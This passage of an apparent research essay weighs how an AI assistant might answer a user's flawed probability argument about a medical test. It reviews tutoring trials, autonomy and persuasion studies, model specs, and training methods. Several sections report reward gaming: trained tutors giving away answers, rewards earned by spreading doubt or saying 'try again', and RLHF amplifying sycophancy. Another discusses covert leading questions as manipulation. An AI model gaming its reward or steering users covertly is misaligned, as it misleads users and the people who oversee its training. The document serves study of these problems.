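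Making it harder to get answers may not be enough either. Koedinger and colleagues describe students who "game" tutoring software by asking for hints until one contains the answer. A cartoon character called Scooter looked angry when students did this and gave them extra exercises on what they had skipped. Observers saw 18% of students gaming with Scooter and 33% without, a marginally significant difference, but the group as a whole learned no more. However, the students who got the most extra exercises caught up with the rest of the class.

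Written explanations from a model don't always harm learning. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help on mathematics skills*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) gave 274 people mathematics problems with help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors, or no help. Only the group with ChatGPT's help learned significantly more than the group with none. But the two kinds of help didn't differ significantly, so the study doesn't show that ChatGPT's was better.

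*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial by Google DeepMind and the education company Eedi with 165 pupils in UK secondary schools. The trial compared hints written in advance, chat with a human tutor, and chat with LearnLM, Google's model for teaching. Pupils who had LearnLM were better at applying what they had learned to new problems than those who had only human tutors.

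Seventeen expert tutors supervised LearnLM and took responsibility for everything it sent, so the trial tested a model and an expert working together. An ordinary user has no expert to stop a wrong correction. The trial also compared whole tutoring services, so it can't show whether pupils learned from LearnLM's questions, its explanations or its patience.

Trials of Socratic chatbots don't yet settle whether it's better to ask students questions or tell them where they went wrong. NeuronFeed's *Socratic AI tutors outperform prompt training approach in programming education* reports an experiment with 66 graduate students on a robotics course at the Swiss university EPFL. Students with a Socratic tutor did about as well on guided assignments as students whose tutor taught them to write better prompts, and did better in a later project. The other tutor didn't specialize in pointing out errors,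 so the experiment didn't test asking against telling.

*Resurrecting Socrates in the Age of AI* (Degen, 2025) is a plan, without results, for a study comparing a Socratic tutor with an ordinary chatbot. The participants will be about 80 trainee biology teachers who are learning to write research questions. Degen predicts that the Socratic group will write worse questions than the chatbot group while they have help and better ones on a new topic, the reverse of what happened with GPT Base.

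Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2024) report in *Enhancing Critical Thinking in Education by means of a Socratic Chatbot* that their tutor supports critical thinking significantly better than standard chatbots, but they tested it with another language model playing the student. As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a trial in which the same AI tutor finds a learner's error and then randomly either names it or asks about it.

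### When a question is enough

Whether a question works depends partly on what the learner already knows, but studies don't consistently show that beginners need explanations and more advanced learners do well with questions.

In *When are tutorial dialogues more effective than reading?* (VanLehn, Graesser and colleagues, 2007), students learned to answer conceptual physics questions, such as whether the earth exerts a force on the sun, by either discussing their answers with a tutor or studying texts. Dialogue was much more effective than reading when beginners worked on material meant for students who had already taken college physics. It had no reliable advantage for either beginners or more advanced students when the material suited their level.

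So a clear explanation at the right level can teach as well as a conversation. But an assistant often doesn't know the user's level, and a conversation lets it find out. The experiment doesn't show that beginners learn best from questions alone, because a tutor in a dialogue can also explain.

The trial by Rosé and colleagues does not support the simple rule either. When they split their students by SAT score, the Socratic group tended to do better among both higher and lower scorers. Neither difference was significant, and there were very few lower scorers.

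A more useful guide is whether the learner has the specific knowledge the question requires. The elevator questions, for instance, work only for a student who knows that accelerating in the direction of travel makes something go faster.

If the user knows that tests produce false alarms and just forgot to count them, asking "How many of the 990 healthy people does the test flag?" is probably enough, because the user will see that 89 false alarms make the 90% conclusion wrong. Another user may correctly answer "89" but see no connection with step 4, because they still think the two proportions are the same. That user needs an explanation of the difference.

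Either user could have written the same six steps, but what they say after "89" will usually show the assistant which one it is talking to. The assistant can then use a new case to check whether the user learned from the correction. If only one person in 1,000 had the disease, someone who tested positive on the same test would have about a 1% chance of having it. A user who says 9% has remembered the assistant's answer but hasn't learned to work it out.

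## Which reply respects the user's autonomy?

A user who answers 9% for every disease is right about one test result but doesn't know how to interpret others. Whether the assistant has respected that user's autonomy depends on what "autonomy" means, and a reply can protect autonomy in one sense while damaging it in another.

### Four things autonomy could mean

One meaning of autonomy is freedom from manipulation, though philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2019 that it is influence hidden from the person it affects. Robert Noggle thinks a manipulator tries to lead someone into a mistaken belief, desire or emotion. He counts a guilt trip as manipulative even when everyone can see it happening. An assistant that secretly steers our user towards 9% seems to be manipulative on the first account, because its influence is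 hidden, but not on Noggle's, because it leads the user out of a mistake.

Autonomy could also mean being able to assess the reasons for a belief. The reply "Your chance is about 9%, not 90%" is open and true, but it gives the user no reasons to assess, while the count of 1,000 people does. More demandingly, autonomy could mean a lasting ability to judge such questions alone, which researchers can measure by how accurately users answer without help. Finally, autonomy can mean authority over one's own values and choices, which in our user's argument are the threshold in step 5 and the decision in step 6.

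None of these meanings requires people to work everything out for themselves. In 2006 Elizabeth Fricker described an ideal knower who takes nobody's word for anything, and argued that a real person who lived like that would know very little. Our user already relies on other people for step 2, since someone else measured the test's error rates. Linda Zagzebski argued in 2012 that deferring to someone can be an exercise of autonomy if you have carefully judged for yourself that they are more likely to get the answer right.

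By that standard, users need a reason to trust an assistant, and a reply they can check helps give them one. A user who redoes the count and finds it correct has learned a little about the assistant's arithmetic, but nothing about its knowledge of Egyptian chronology.

### Do questions respect autonomy more than statements?

The argument for asking questions is that the user has to do the reasoning and has no verdict from the assistant to defer to. A user can accept the figure of 9% without understanding it, but to answer "How many of the healthy people test positive?" they have to work out the 89 and see that it matters to step 4. If they reach the right answer, they believe it for a reason they have examined.

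The most famous demonstration is in Plato's *Meno*. Socrates asks an enslaved boy who has never studied geometry how to draw a square with twice the area of a two-foot square. The boy doubles the sides, and Socrates gets him to see that this quadruples the area. The boy then tries three-foot sides, which give nine square feet instead of eight, and admits that he doesn't know. Socrates draws the diagonal of the original square and asks about the area of the square built on it. The boy counts eight square feet, and Socrates claims to have taught him nothing.

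Readers have long objected that Socrates supplied the answer when he drew the diagonal. The boy checked the area himself, so he could assess the reason for the answer, but he didn't choose the line and might not think of it next time. Socrates half concedes this when he compares the boy's new beliefs to a dream and says the boy would need to go over the same questions many times, in many ways, to have knowledge.

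Socrates was at least leading the boy to the truth. Questions with planned answers can lead people anywhere:

> Would you rather find out about a serious disease early than late? Does this test detect the disease in nine out of ten people who have it? Did you test positive? Then what would you gain by waiting?

The user can truthfully answer yes three times, say "nothing", and take the first pill. Asking these questions is a form of paltering, and it is harder to catch than the ordinary kind because the assistant makes no statement that anyone can check. The user supplies every answer in both this series and the one that ends at 9 in 98, but this harmful series leaves out the healthy people whom the test flags, and someone who hasn't thought of them won't notice the omission.

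Open disagreement gives the user something to contest. If the assistant says that step 4 doesn't follow and gives its count, the user can answer that they took the test because of symptoms, so one in 100 is the wrong starting point. The assistant then has to defend its claim or revise it. If the assistant instead leads the user to a conclusion by asking questions, the user has to object to their own answers to contest it. They may also examine the conclusion less carefully. Trouche and colleagues found that people were less critical of arguments they took to be their own, but the experiment didn't include conclusions that someone had led people to, so this is a conjecture.

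But giving users something to contest helps only those who are willing to contest it. In the exercise experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people followed the AI's bad advice more than half the time, even though it came with reasons they could have disputed. A question may be the only way to get a user who defers that readily to think.

The objection to questions is really an objection to hiding the view behind them, and an assistant can remove it in one sentence:

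> I get a much lower figure than you at step 4. Would you like me to explain why, or would you rather look for the reason yourself by working out how many healthy people the test flags?

Clarifying questions never had the problem, because the assistant doesn't know the answer.

### What happens when people know the aim

Being open about an aim could make persuasion less effective, if persuasion works partly because people don't notice it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, measured this effect in an experiment in July 2026, the week before a rule in the EU's AI Act took effect that requires chatbots to identify themselves as AI. They think covert influence is objectionable because its purpose is concealed, and a label that only identifies the speaker as an AI does not reveal that purpose.

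In the experiment, 1,500 UK adults each talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. One group saw no label. A second saw a prominent notice that the content was AI-generated. A third saw the same notice along with the chatbot's instructions, which were to argue for the policy with facts and evidence and not to reveal that goal. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale with no label, 13.1 with the AI label and 6.3 with the label and instructions.

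The AI label added almost no information, since at least 98% of every group knew they had been talking to a chatbot. People who saw the instructions reported arguing back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative, but they still wrote slightly more messages on average than the group with no label.

The experiment can't show which part of the disclosure mattered. People learned that the chatbot wanted to persuade them and that it had orders to hide this, and the second fact alone would put many people off. An assistant with an honest aim and no orders to hide it might lose less by disclosing that aim.

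A vaguer warning had a similar effect in Orchinik and Rand (2026), *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, some people read beforehand that language models can be "prompted" to persuade and may present only one side of an issue. The warning cut the change in their political views by about 48%. In the second experiment, also telling people which side the AI would argue for had no detectable further effect. General trust in AI didn't fall significantly.

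These results may not conflict with *Just the Facts*, in which warning people that the AI would try to change their minds didn't detectably weaken its effect on conspiracy beliefs. The conspiracy experiment was too small to rule out a drop as steep as the one in the policy experiments. Halving the effect of the standard dialogue would have meant a loss of about 5.5 points, and the data were compatible with a loss of up to 6.

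If the difference is real, the subject matter could explain it. Orchinik and Rand point out that political issues usually have reasonable arguments on both sides, and that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs. Someone who learns that a speaker will present only one side of a policy has good reason to discount what they hear, because the speaker would have found favorable facts whether or not the policy was good. But a physical fact, such as that a rod along the top of a flag holds it out, is true regardless of who mentions it.

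The count of 1,000 people is like the rod, so the user loses nothing by knowing that the assistant wants to change their mind. A disputing reply that uses selected facts about side effects is more like the policy arguments, and the user should trust it less once they know how the assistant chose the facts.

Neither set of experiments can show whether disclosure makes people more discerning. The positions weren't true or false, so nobody could measure whether people resisted bad arguments more often than good ones. A warning that halved the effect of every correction, right or wrong, would protect people from manipulation but also leave more of them with false beliefs.

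### A month with a persuasive chatbot

An assistant can be open, accurate and easy to check without making people better at judging on their own. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, using news headlines and pictures, some real and some made by AI. Participants attended three sessions over a month. In each session, they judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot, judged them again, and then judged new items without help.

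The chatbot ran on GPT-4o with web search. It gave people who had misjudged an item evidence and tried to persuade them of the right answer, and it backed up those who had judged correctly. When people began a conversation with a wrong answer, they changed it 81% of the time. The chatbot raised accuracy on the discussed items by about 21 percentage points on average.

When people judged new items straight after using the chatbot, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week four than in the first session. Almost all of the fall came from mistaking fake items for real ones. Accuracy on real items stayed about the same, so people hadn't become more suspicious of everything.

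The experiment can't establish that the chatbot damaged people's judgement, because everyone used it and there was no comparison group. If people without a chatbot had also lost 10 points, because they were bored or because the later fakes were harder, the chatbot would account for only about 5 of the 15 points lost. The final sample was also small. Of 105 recruits, 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded 10 more for failing attention checks, which left 67.

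The 15.3-point fall comes from tests at the end of each session, when people had just spent a long time talking to a chatbot. At the start of each session, before any help, accuracy was 6.8 points lower in week four than in week one, but this difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval from a 15.3-point fall to a 1.7-point rise). Rani and colleagues suggest that short-term dependence or tiredness caused some of the decline in end-of-session scores, and that people partly recovered between sessions. The safest reading is that people showed no sign of learning after a month of accurate, persuasive help.

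Eighteen of the 67 participants felt otherwise. They began sceptical of the chatbot and came to believe it was teaching them. A more perceptive participant mentioned that the chatbot had checked stories against several sources and said, "They did this for me, so I was fairly passive in this process." A user who sends an assistant one argument after another and reads only the verdicts could become passive in the same way.

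Rani and colleagues also looked at which of the chatbot's habits were associated with better judgement of fakes. When it asked more guiding questions, people tended to do slightly worse during the conversation (a correlation of −0.18, which could be chance) and better on new items afterwards (0.29, p = 0.047). An advocate of questions would predict this pattern, but the evidence is weak because the researchers tested about 20 habits against several measures of accuracy, and one comparison in 20 will look this good by luck.

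The correlation between guiding questions and accuracy before each conversation was stronger, at 0.46. The questions may have taught people something that lasted until the next session, or the chatbot may have asked more questions of people who were already good at the task. Asking people how confident they were correlated with worse judgement afterwards (−0.42), so even if guiding questions did teach people something, it matters which questions an assistant asks.

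### Withholding the answer for the user's own good

If better evidence showed that users learn more when they find the fault themselves, an assistant might withhold its diagnosis of step 4 for the user's benefit. Philosophers call this epistemic paternalism, a term Alvin Goldman introduced in 1991. One of his examples is that judges sometimes keep a defendant's earlier crimes from the jury, because jurors would probably give them too much weight.

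Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij, who defended epistemic paternalism in a 2013 book, defines it as interfering with another person's inquiry, without consulting them, in order to improve what they believe or understand. He argues that this is sometimes justified, partly because people are too confident in their own judgement to accept help voluntarily.

By this definition, a reply that only asks questions can be the most paternalistic, even though it looks the most respectful. Our user asked whether the argument holds. If the assistant knows it doesn't, but only asks questions because it thinks struggling will do the user good, it withholds the information they asked for without consulting them. A locating reply doesn't withhold that information. A disputing reply can also be paternalistic if the assistant leaves out a true fact for fear that the user will misread it, such as that a positive test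 makes illness about nine times as likely as before.

Asking a question doesn't interfere with the user's choice if the assistant gives the answer when asked, which the questioning agent in the study by Gmeiner and colleagues never did. The assistant can also avoid the problem by first asking the user which they prefer. If a student says "don't tell me, I want to find it," they have chosen the questions, and an assistant that answers "step 4" overrides their wishes.

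Ahlstrom-Vij doesn't give general permission to withhold a diagnosis of the user's error, because he requires evidence that the people affected will very probably be better off epistemically. The experiments on questioning and tutoring don't provide that evidence, and the case for withholding is even weaker when the user is about to take a pill.

### Whose threshold is it?

Step 5 sets the chance of illness above which treatment is worthwhile, and the assistant has no special authority over it. It can still show the user what their threshold implies. Let *B* be how much treatment helps someone who is ill, and *H* how much it harms someone who is healthy. If the chance of illness is *p*, and the only choice is between treating now and not treating, then treatment does more good than harm on average when

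pB > (1 − p)H, or p > H ÷ (B + H)

The user's threshold of 50% is right only if *B* and *H* are equal, meaning that needless side effects are exactly as bad as missing out on a treatment they needed. The user may believe that, or may have chosen "more likely than not" just because it sounded sensible.

At the correct chance of 9 in 98, treatment is worthwhile if *B* is more than 89 ÷ 9, or about ten, times as large as *H*. Someone who fears the disease that much more than the pills could accept the correction and still reasonably start treatment, although it might be better to take a second test first. The reply "your chance is only 9%, so you shouldn't start" therefore contains a value judgement, though it sounds like arithmetic.

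The locating reply leaves all this alone, which avoids imposing a threshold but may also leave the user with one they have never examined. Here a question is clearly better than a statement:

> Your rule treats unnecessary side effects as just as bad as going untreated when you're ill. Is that how you see it?

Only the user knows the answer to a question about their own values, so the assistant can't have planned one. "Do you really want to put up with those side effects for a 9% chance?" is also a question about values, but its wording shows how the assistant would weigh the side effects against that chance. The assistant can also push the user by choosing which true description to give. "You have a 9% chance of being ill" and "you are nine times as likely to be ill as before the test" describe the same result, and a user who hears both is harder to push in either direction.

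### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its assistants to behave. OpenAI announced a new version in October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new version reorganized the guidance around five values, including honesty and transparency, and human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

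Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI's model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. It may take a side when someone asks it to, but should otherwise approach questions objectively. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully live up to the rulebook.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as writing that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines their agency "by substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". The model should instead consider how the user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think again. It can then raise those points and "help the user reflect", without treating its guess about what they would decide as their decision. Mowshowitz sums up the position as warning people who are about to do something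 foolish and then letting them do it. He also reports that OpenAI kept its red lines, which in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) include not allowing anyone to use its models for manipulation or "for undermining human autonomy".

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says that Claude should be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic" when it disagrees with someone. It also wants Claude to support people's independent thinking, and it treats any influence Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong. A series of leading questions with a hidden purpose would fail that test even if it led the user to the right answer.

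These principles rule out flattering the user or secretly pushing the user's threshold up or down. They don't settle whether the assistant should name step 4 or let the user look for it. Being truthful about what the model knows favors naming it, while strengthening the user's ability to understand might favor asking a question. The rule about taking sides is also hard to apply, because the six steps the user wants checked include both an inference with a right answer and a value judgement without one.

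Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's document have obvious answers and give little guidance in difficult cases. A flawed argument can easily be one of those cases. OpenAI now wants its models to use memories of past conversations to infer what people want. Suppose the assistant remembers that our user has made the mistake in step 4 twice before, and both times accepted the correction and ended the conversation. The assistant could treat this as a reason to teach the user why the step is wrong, or as evidence that the user has only ever wanted the correction.

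## How could an assistant be trained to reply well?

How an assistant treats a user who keeps making the same mistake depends largely on which replies its training rewarded, even if the company has written down how it should respond. After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually adjust it using people's preferences. Raters compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the assistant learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback.

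### What raters can't see

A slight bias among raters can become a strong habit in the assistant. The usual way of turning choices into scores assumes that

odds that raters prefer A to B = e^(score of A − score of B)

Suppose reply A agrees with the user's flawed argument, reply B corrects it, and raters choose A 60% of the time. The odds are 60:40, or 1.5, so A's score is higher than B's by ln 1.5, about 0.41. The assistant is then trained to raise its score, while a penalty of strength β keeps it close to the original model. In the mathematical ideal, training multiplies the odds of writing A instead of B by e^(0.41/β), regardless of which reply is right. With β = 0.1, a common setting, that is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. An assistant that started out writing A and B equally often would then write A 98% of the time, though real training usually stops short of this ideal.

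Raters may well have such a bias. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, people who half believed a conspiracy theory thought the model that promoted it had the stronger arguments. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people barely noticed a fluent persuader's errors. This evidence is indirect, because the participants were not professional raters, who may check facts and have no stake in the argument.

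Even careful raters judge a reply before knowing what the user will do with it. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) point out in *The Assistance Dilemma* that rewards for single replies penalize a question whose value only becomes clear several turns later. The same problem affects explanations, since raters might like "Your chance is about 9%" as much as the count of 1,000 people, although only the count would help the user with the next test result.

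### Training on labelled mistakes

To learn to name a faulty step, a model needs examples in which someone has marked it. In *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation*, Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar (2026) started from two collections of step-by-step mathematics solutions with labelled errors. For each wrong solution, GPT-5 wrote a good tutor's reply. GPT-4.1 then wrote five worse versions, which contained a factual error, overlooked the mistake, missed the student's real misunderstanding, gave away the final answer or used unclear wording. This produced 29,390 pairs, each with a better and a worse reply.

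Small models first learned to imitate good replies. They then trained on the pairs by direct preference optimization, which makes the better reply in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. The researchers also varied whether the tutor received the correct solution and a note saying whether the student was right. GPT-5 judged how many replies were factually correct. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the results were:

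| Solution and note provided? | Training | Correct replies to wrong solutions | Correct replies to right solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Imitation | 21.5% | 69.1% |
| No | Imitation, then pairs | 42.2% | 54.1% |
| Yes | Imitation | 39.7% | 78.1% |
| Yes | Imitation, then pairs | 42.6% | 76.2% |

Without the extra information, training on the pairs made the tutor better at replying to wrong solutions but worse at replying to right ones. A likely reason is that every pair involved a wrong solution. Similarly, when Cheng and colleagues' small model learned to reject false statements, it also began to reject more true ones. The training pairs for an assistant that checks arguments should therefore include many in which the better reply is "this step holds".

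The best version was also trained on 20,000 extra pairs that penalized copying a wrong number, and 70% of its replies were factually correct. When graded by GPT-5, 45% of the correct replies clearly showed where the mistake was, compared with 68% when graded by a smaller model.

Petukhova and colleagues suggest using separate components to solve the problem, check the student's solution and write the reply. For our user, the assistant would work out the chance of illness from steps 1 to 3 before looking at step 4. The tutor in the experiment received a solution known to be correct, so the results show the most that such a check could achieve. An assistant that works out its own solution can get it wrong and then "correct" a user who was right.

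### Resisting bad arguments without becoming stubborn

When an assistant disputes a user's argument, the user may respond with another argument, and the assistant then has to decide whether to change its mind. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, trained models to make this decision. They had two small models discuss trivia questions for up to four turns. At each turn, a model wrote several possible replies, some to persuade the other model and some to resist or accept its answer, so each discussion branched into a tree.

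A reply earns one point if its answer is right, plus all the points earned by the replies that follow from it. Suppose the right answer is 9%, the assistant has given it, and the user insists on 90%. If the assistant holds to 9% and both possible continuations also end at 9%, its reply earns three points. If it gives in and only one of two continuations returns to 9%, its reply earns one. The training compares the two replies and favors the one that held to 9%. When the assistant is wrong, the same rule favors giving in.

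The researchers trained some models only on examples of resisting, some only on examples of accepting, and some on an equal mix. They then tested them on discussions in which half the challenges were right and half were wrong. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B:

| Training | Kept a right answer | Accepted a right correction | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Accepting only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
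| Resisting only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

A model trained only on examples of resisting can do well in training by always disagreeing, regardless of the other side's argument. Some of these models refused to answer questions, which helps explain why they didn't keep more of their right answers than the untrained model. When the examples include both resisting and accepting challenges, the model has to learn something that separates good challenges from bad ones.

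The model seems to have learned a fairly crude method, which is to compare how plausible the two answers are and hardly assess the reasons for them. For an 8-billion-parameter version, the researchers could predict about 96% of its decisions from only the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative. How confident the other side sounded made no significant difference, which is welcome, since a confident tone often sways models.

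That works for trivia, where a plausible answer is usually right. It could fail with our user, because 9% sounds implausible for a test that catches 90% of cases. It could also lead the assistant to ignore a good new reason, such as "I took the test because I have symptoms". To address this, developers could train the assistant on pairs of conversations that reach the same conclusion, one by a good argument and the other by a bad one, so that it can't make the right decision from the answer's plausibility alone.

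### Teaching a model to ask

Petukhova and colleagues built AI mathematics tutors to guide students without revealing the final answer. In a small comparison with GPT-5, ten annotators preferred the best of these tutors 54% of the time. When they rejected GPT-5, the most common reason was that it gave the answer away. The researchers did not test whether students learned more.

In *SocraticRepair*, Kopytskyi, Seyedebrahimi and Yang (2026) trained a model to question students about faulty computer programs. GPT-5-mini played both tutor and student in 1,213 conversations, and another model checked each turn. The tutor worked from a plan of three to eight things the student should come to understand or fix. The conversation ended only when the program passed its tests and the student had also shown all of these, because a student can fix a program and still hold the misconception that caused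 the fault.

A 7-billion-parameter model then learned to imitate the tutor. It gave away the solution too early in 1.9% of its turns, compared with 7.4% for GPT-4o, and a judge model rated its questions as better. But it was less often technically correct, and its conversations took about eight rounds instead of five. The trained model was also supposed to write the plans, but only 11 of its 53 attempts were technically valid, so the researchers compared the tutors using plans that GPT-4o had written and another model had checked. Because the trained model didn't reliably learn what to ask about, an assistant like it could lead a user carefully through the wrong step.

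Developers can also get an assistant to question users without training it. LFTutor, which Shi and colleagues built on Toulmin's model of argument, is a set of instructions for an existing language model. In their pilot, the plain model often failed to challenge the simulated student. It also strayed from the fallacy in 35% of dialogues and used terms such as "ad hominem" without explaining them in 43%.

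Before choosing how to reply, LFTutor compares the user's message with a list of points already in dispute. If the user is only repeating an old argument, it asks for a new one. Otherwise, it asks for evidence, challenges an assumption or refutes the argument, depending on what the argument lacks. If the user has asked what the objection is, it explains that first. After writing the reply, LFTutor calls the model a second time to check that the reply does what it chose to do, and rewrites the reply if it doesn't.

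Our user has given a claim and evidence for it, but no rule connecting them, so LFTutor would challenge the assumption. If the user answered, "A test that catches 90% of cases is right 90% of the time", the argument would be complete, and LFTutor would refute it.

In simulated dialogues, LFTutor held its position 88% of the time, compared with 9% for plain GPT-4o and 48% for GPT-4o given a warning about the common faults. Without the final check, the share of dialogues in which LFTutor properly asked for evidence fell from 96% to 55%.

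However, every text in these dialogues contained a fallacy, so a tutor that never changed its position, like the models that learned only to resist, would have scored perfectly. The test with people was also narrow, with 20 participants debating only two passages. They rated LFTutor's helpfulness at 4.15 out of 5, compared with 3.35 for the plain model, but such ratings have the same weakness as preference training.

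### Rewarding what the student can do afterwards

Reinforcement learning can reward a tutor for its student's results instead of for ratings. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) had a small model tutor another model, which played the student. The reward was how often the student solved the problem after the conversation, minus a penalty if judge models flagged the tutor for giving away the answer or teaching badly.

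With no penalty, the student's success rate rose by 36.2 points, but the tutor gave away the solution in 89.5% of conversations. With a penalty of 0.5, the gain was 30.9 points and the tutor gave away the solution in 25.1%. With a penalty of 1.5, the figures were 21.2 points and 5.4%. The student retried the same problem with the conversation still in view, so the tutor could earn the reward most easily by stating the answer.

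Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PEARL*, avoided that by having a judge model score the conversation itself on eight aspects of teaching. Their tutor's score for not giving away answers rose from 41 to 77 out of 100. But the reward is the judge model's rating of the teaching, so it still doesn't depend on whether the student can do anything new.

Macina and colleagues changed the test instead. Their simulated student had to solve a new problem of the same kind, and it could see only its own side of the conversation. The reward was

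gain = (success after − success before) ÷ (1 − success before)

so a student who went from 20% to 60% would earn the tutor 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5. If success fell, the reward was simply the size of the fall, as a negative number. The tutor received a fixed penalty instead if it said anything false or handed over the solution.

A new problem and hidden replies were not enough to stop a tutor from giving answers away. A small tutor trained without the fixed penalty gave away the solution in 61% of conversations, compared with 31% for one trained with it. The student's gain was almost the same, at 0.23 without the penalty and 0.25 with it. Giving the answer away no longer raised the tutor's reward, but without the penalty it didn't lower the reward either, so the tutor kept doing it.

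An assistant shouldn't simply copy the rule against giving the solution. The user asked whether the argument holds, and a clear explanation of step 4 more or less answers that. Training on this rule would discourage the reply that locates the error, even if that reply taught the user just as much.

Hiding the tutor's words also favors questions, because an explanation counts only if the student repeats it. A real user can remember an explanation without repeating it. So if a tutor trained this way ends up asking more questions, as the largest one did, that isn't evidence that questions teach people better.

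### A reward for our user, and how to game it

A reward for checking arguments could depend on how a simulated user judges 16 new arguments about medical tests after the conversation. Eight repeat the mistake in step 4 for other diseases. The other eight are sound, for example because half the group is ill, so a positive result does mean about a 91% chance of being ill. The assistant receives the gain defined above if everything it said was true, and a penalty otherwise. The new arguments don't test step 5, because the user's threshold has no correct answer.

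Suppose eight of the 16 arguments are bad and the user accepts all 16 at first, getting half right. After a good explanation, the user rejects six of the bad arguments and still accepts all the sound ones, getting 14 out of 16 right. The reward is (0.875 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 0.75. If the assistant only makes the user suspicious of every medical test, the user rejects all 16 and again gets half right, so the reward is zero.

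The sound arguments are essential because without them, training would favor an assistant that spreads general doubt. If all 16 arguments were bad, the suspicious user would go from 0% to 100% and earn the assistant the full reward of 1, while the good explanation would still earn only 0.75.

Simulated users who give in too easily are harder to guard against. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026) asked seven models to play students who had made a particular mistake. A teacher then explained that mistake, explained a different one, or just said that the answer was wrong. On arithmetic problems, one small model switched to the right answer 94%, 93% and 92% of the time respectively. The model could already solve the problems, and any criticism prompted it to do so.

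With students like this, an assistant earns almost as much reward for "That's not right, try again" as for finding the faulty step. If longer replies lost 3% of their reward, the explanation would earn 0.94 × 0.97, or about 0.91, and "try again" would earn 0.92. Training would then teach the assistant to stop explaining. A penalty for false statements wouldn't help, because "That's not right" is true. Unlike these students, our user doesn't already know the answer, so they would try again and get 90%.

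Do and colleagues propose training the simulated students to be more selective. They score a student by how often it corrects itself after relevant feedback, minus the average for the other two kinds of feedback. The small model above scores about 0.01, and training on suitable examples raised scores by up to 0.56. But this measure penalizes any correction after "That's wrong", and real people sometimes find their own mistake once they know there is one. If simulated students never did this, simple prompts would look useless.

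Another option is to simulate the student with a weak model, as Macina and colleagues did, so that the mistakes are its own and not faked. That removes the hidden knowledge, but *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) warns that tutors trained with a single simulator can learn shortcuts that work only on it.

Simulated users can also be better than real users at catching the assistant's errors. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, compared real users' replies to chatbots with replies that models wrote in their place. When the chatbot challenged something the user had said, one GPT-based simulator pushed back 21% of the time if the challenge was correct and 49% if it was wrong, according to a judge model. Real users pushed back 19% and 24% of the time, respectively. In training, this simulator would often object to an assistant's wrong corrections, while real users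 would let most of them pass. Some other simulators responded to disagreement more like real users, so developers need to check the one they use.

Training simulated students on records of real learners can make them more realistic. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StudentSim*, trained simulated chess players on real games and used them to train a tutor. Competitive players found no misleading errors in 90.5% of its replies, compared with 71.6% for a tutor whose simulated student was GPT-5.4 and 75.7% for one with no reinforcement learning. Training a tutor with an unrealistic student may be worse than skipping that training. But the reward for the best tutor also included a direct penalty for misdescribing the board, which the GPT-5.4 version lacked, so realism may not explain the whole difference. When the researchers tested how well their simulated players took advice, they gave only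 advice that pointed to the right move, so a player that followed bad advice just as readily would also have passed.

Finally, a reward reinforces only behavior that helps before the test. The largest tutor that Macina and colleagues trained asked students to justify their reasoning more than twice as often as before, but it stopped asking them to work on their own. Independent work helps students over many problems, but each training conversation covered only one. An assistant trained on single conversations could likewise become very good at guiding our user through each new test result without ever suggesting that they try the next one alone.

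## How could its replies be evaluated?

Developers can check whether training has worked by grading the assistant's replies, or by measuring what people believe and can do after reading them. Grading is much cheaper, and researchers who study AI tutors have developed it furthest.

### Grading the reply

For a tutor's reply to a student's mistake in mathematics, Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation*, propose eight questions:

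- Does the reply recognize that there is a mistake?
- Does it point to where the mistake is?
- Does it reveal the final answer?
- Does it give correct and relevant guidance, such as a hint or an explanation?
- Is it clear what the student should do next?
- Is it consistent with what the student said before?
- Is its tone encouraging, neutral or offensive?
- Does it sound natural?

A good tutor's reply has an encouraging tone and doesn't reveal the answer. Graders answer the other six questions with "yes", "to some extent" or "no", and "yes" is the best grade.

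Four trained annotators used these questions to grade 1,596 replies by seven models and by human tutors. The replies belong to 192 conversations that end with a student's mistake or confusion, and the whole collection is called MRBench. These are the shares of replies that got the best grade on four of the questions:

| Tutor | Recognized the mistake | Located it | Withheld the answer | Gave guidance |
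|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94% | 84% | 53% | 76% |
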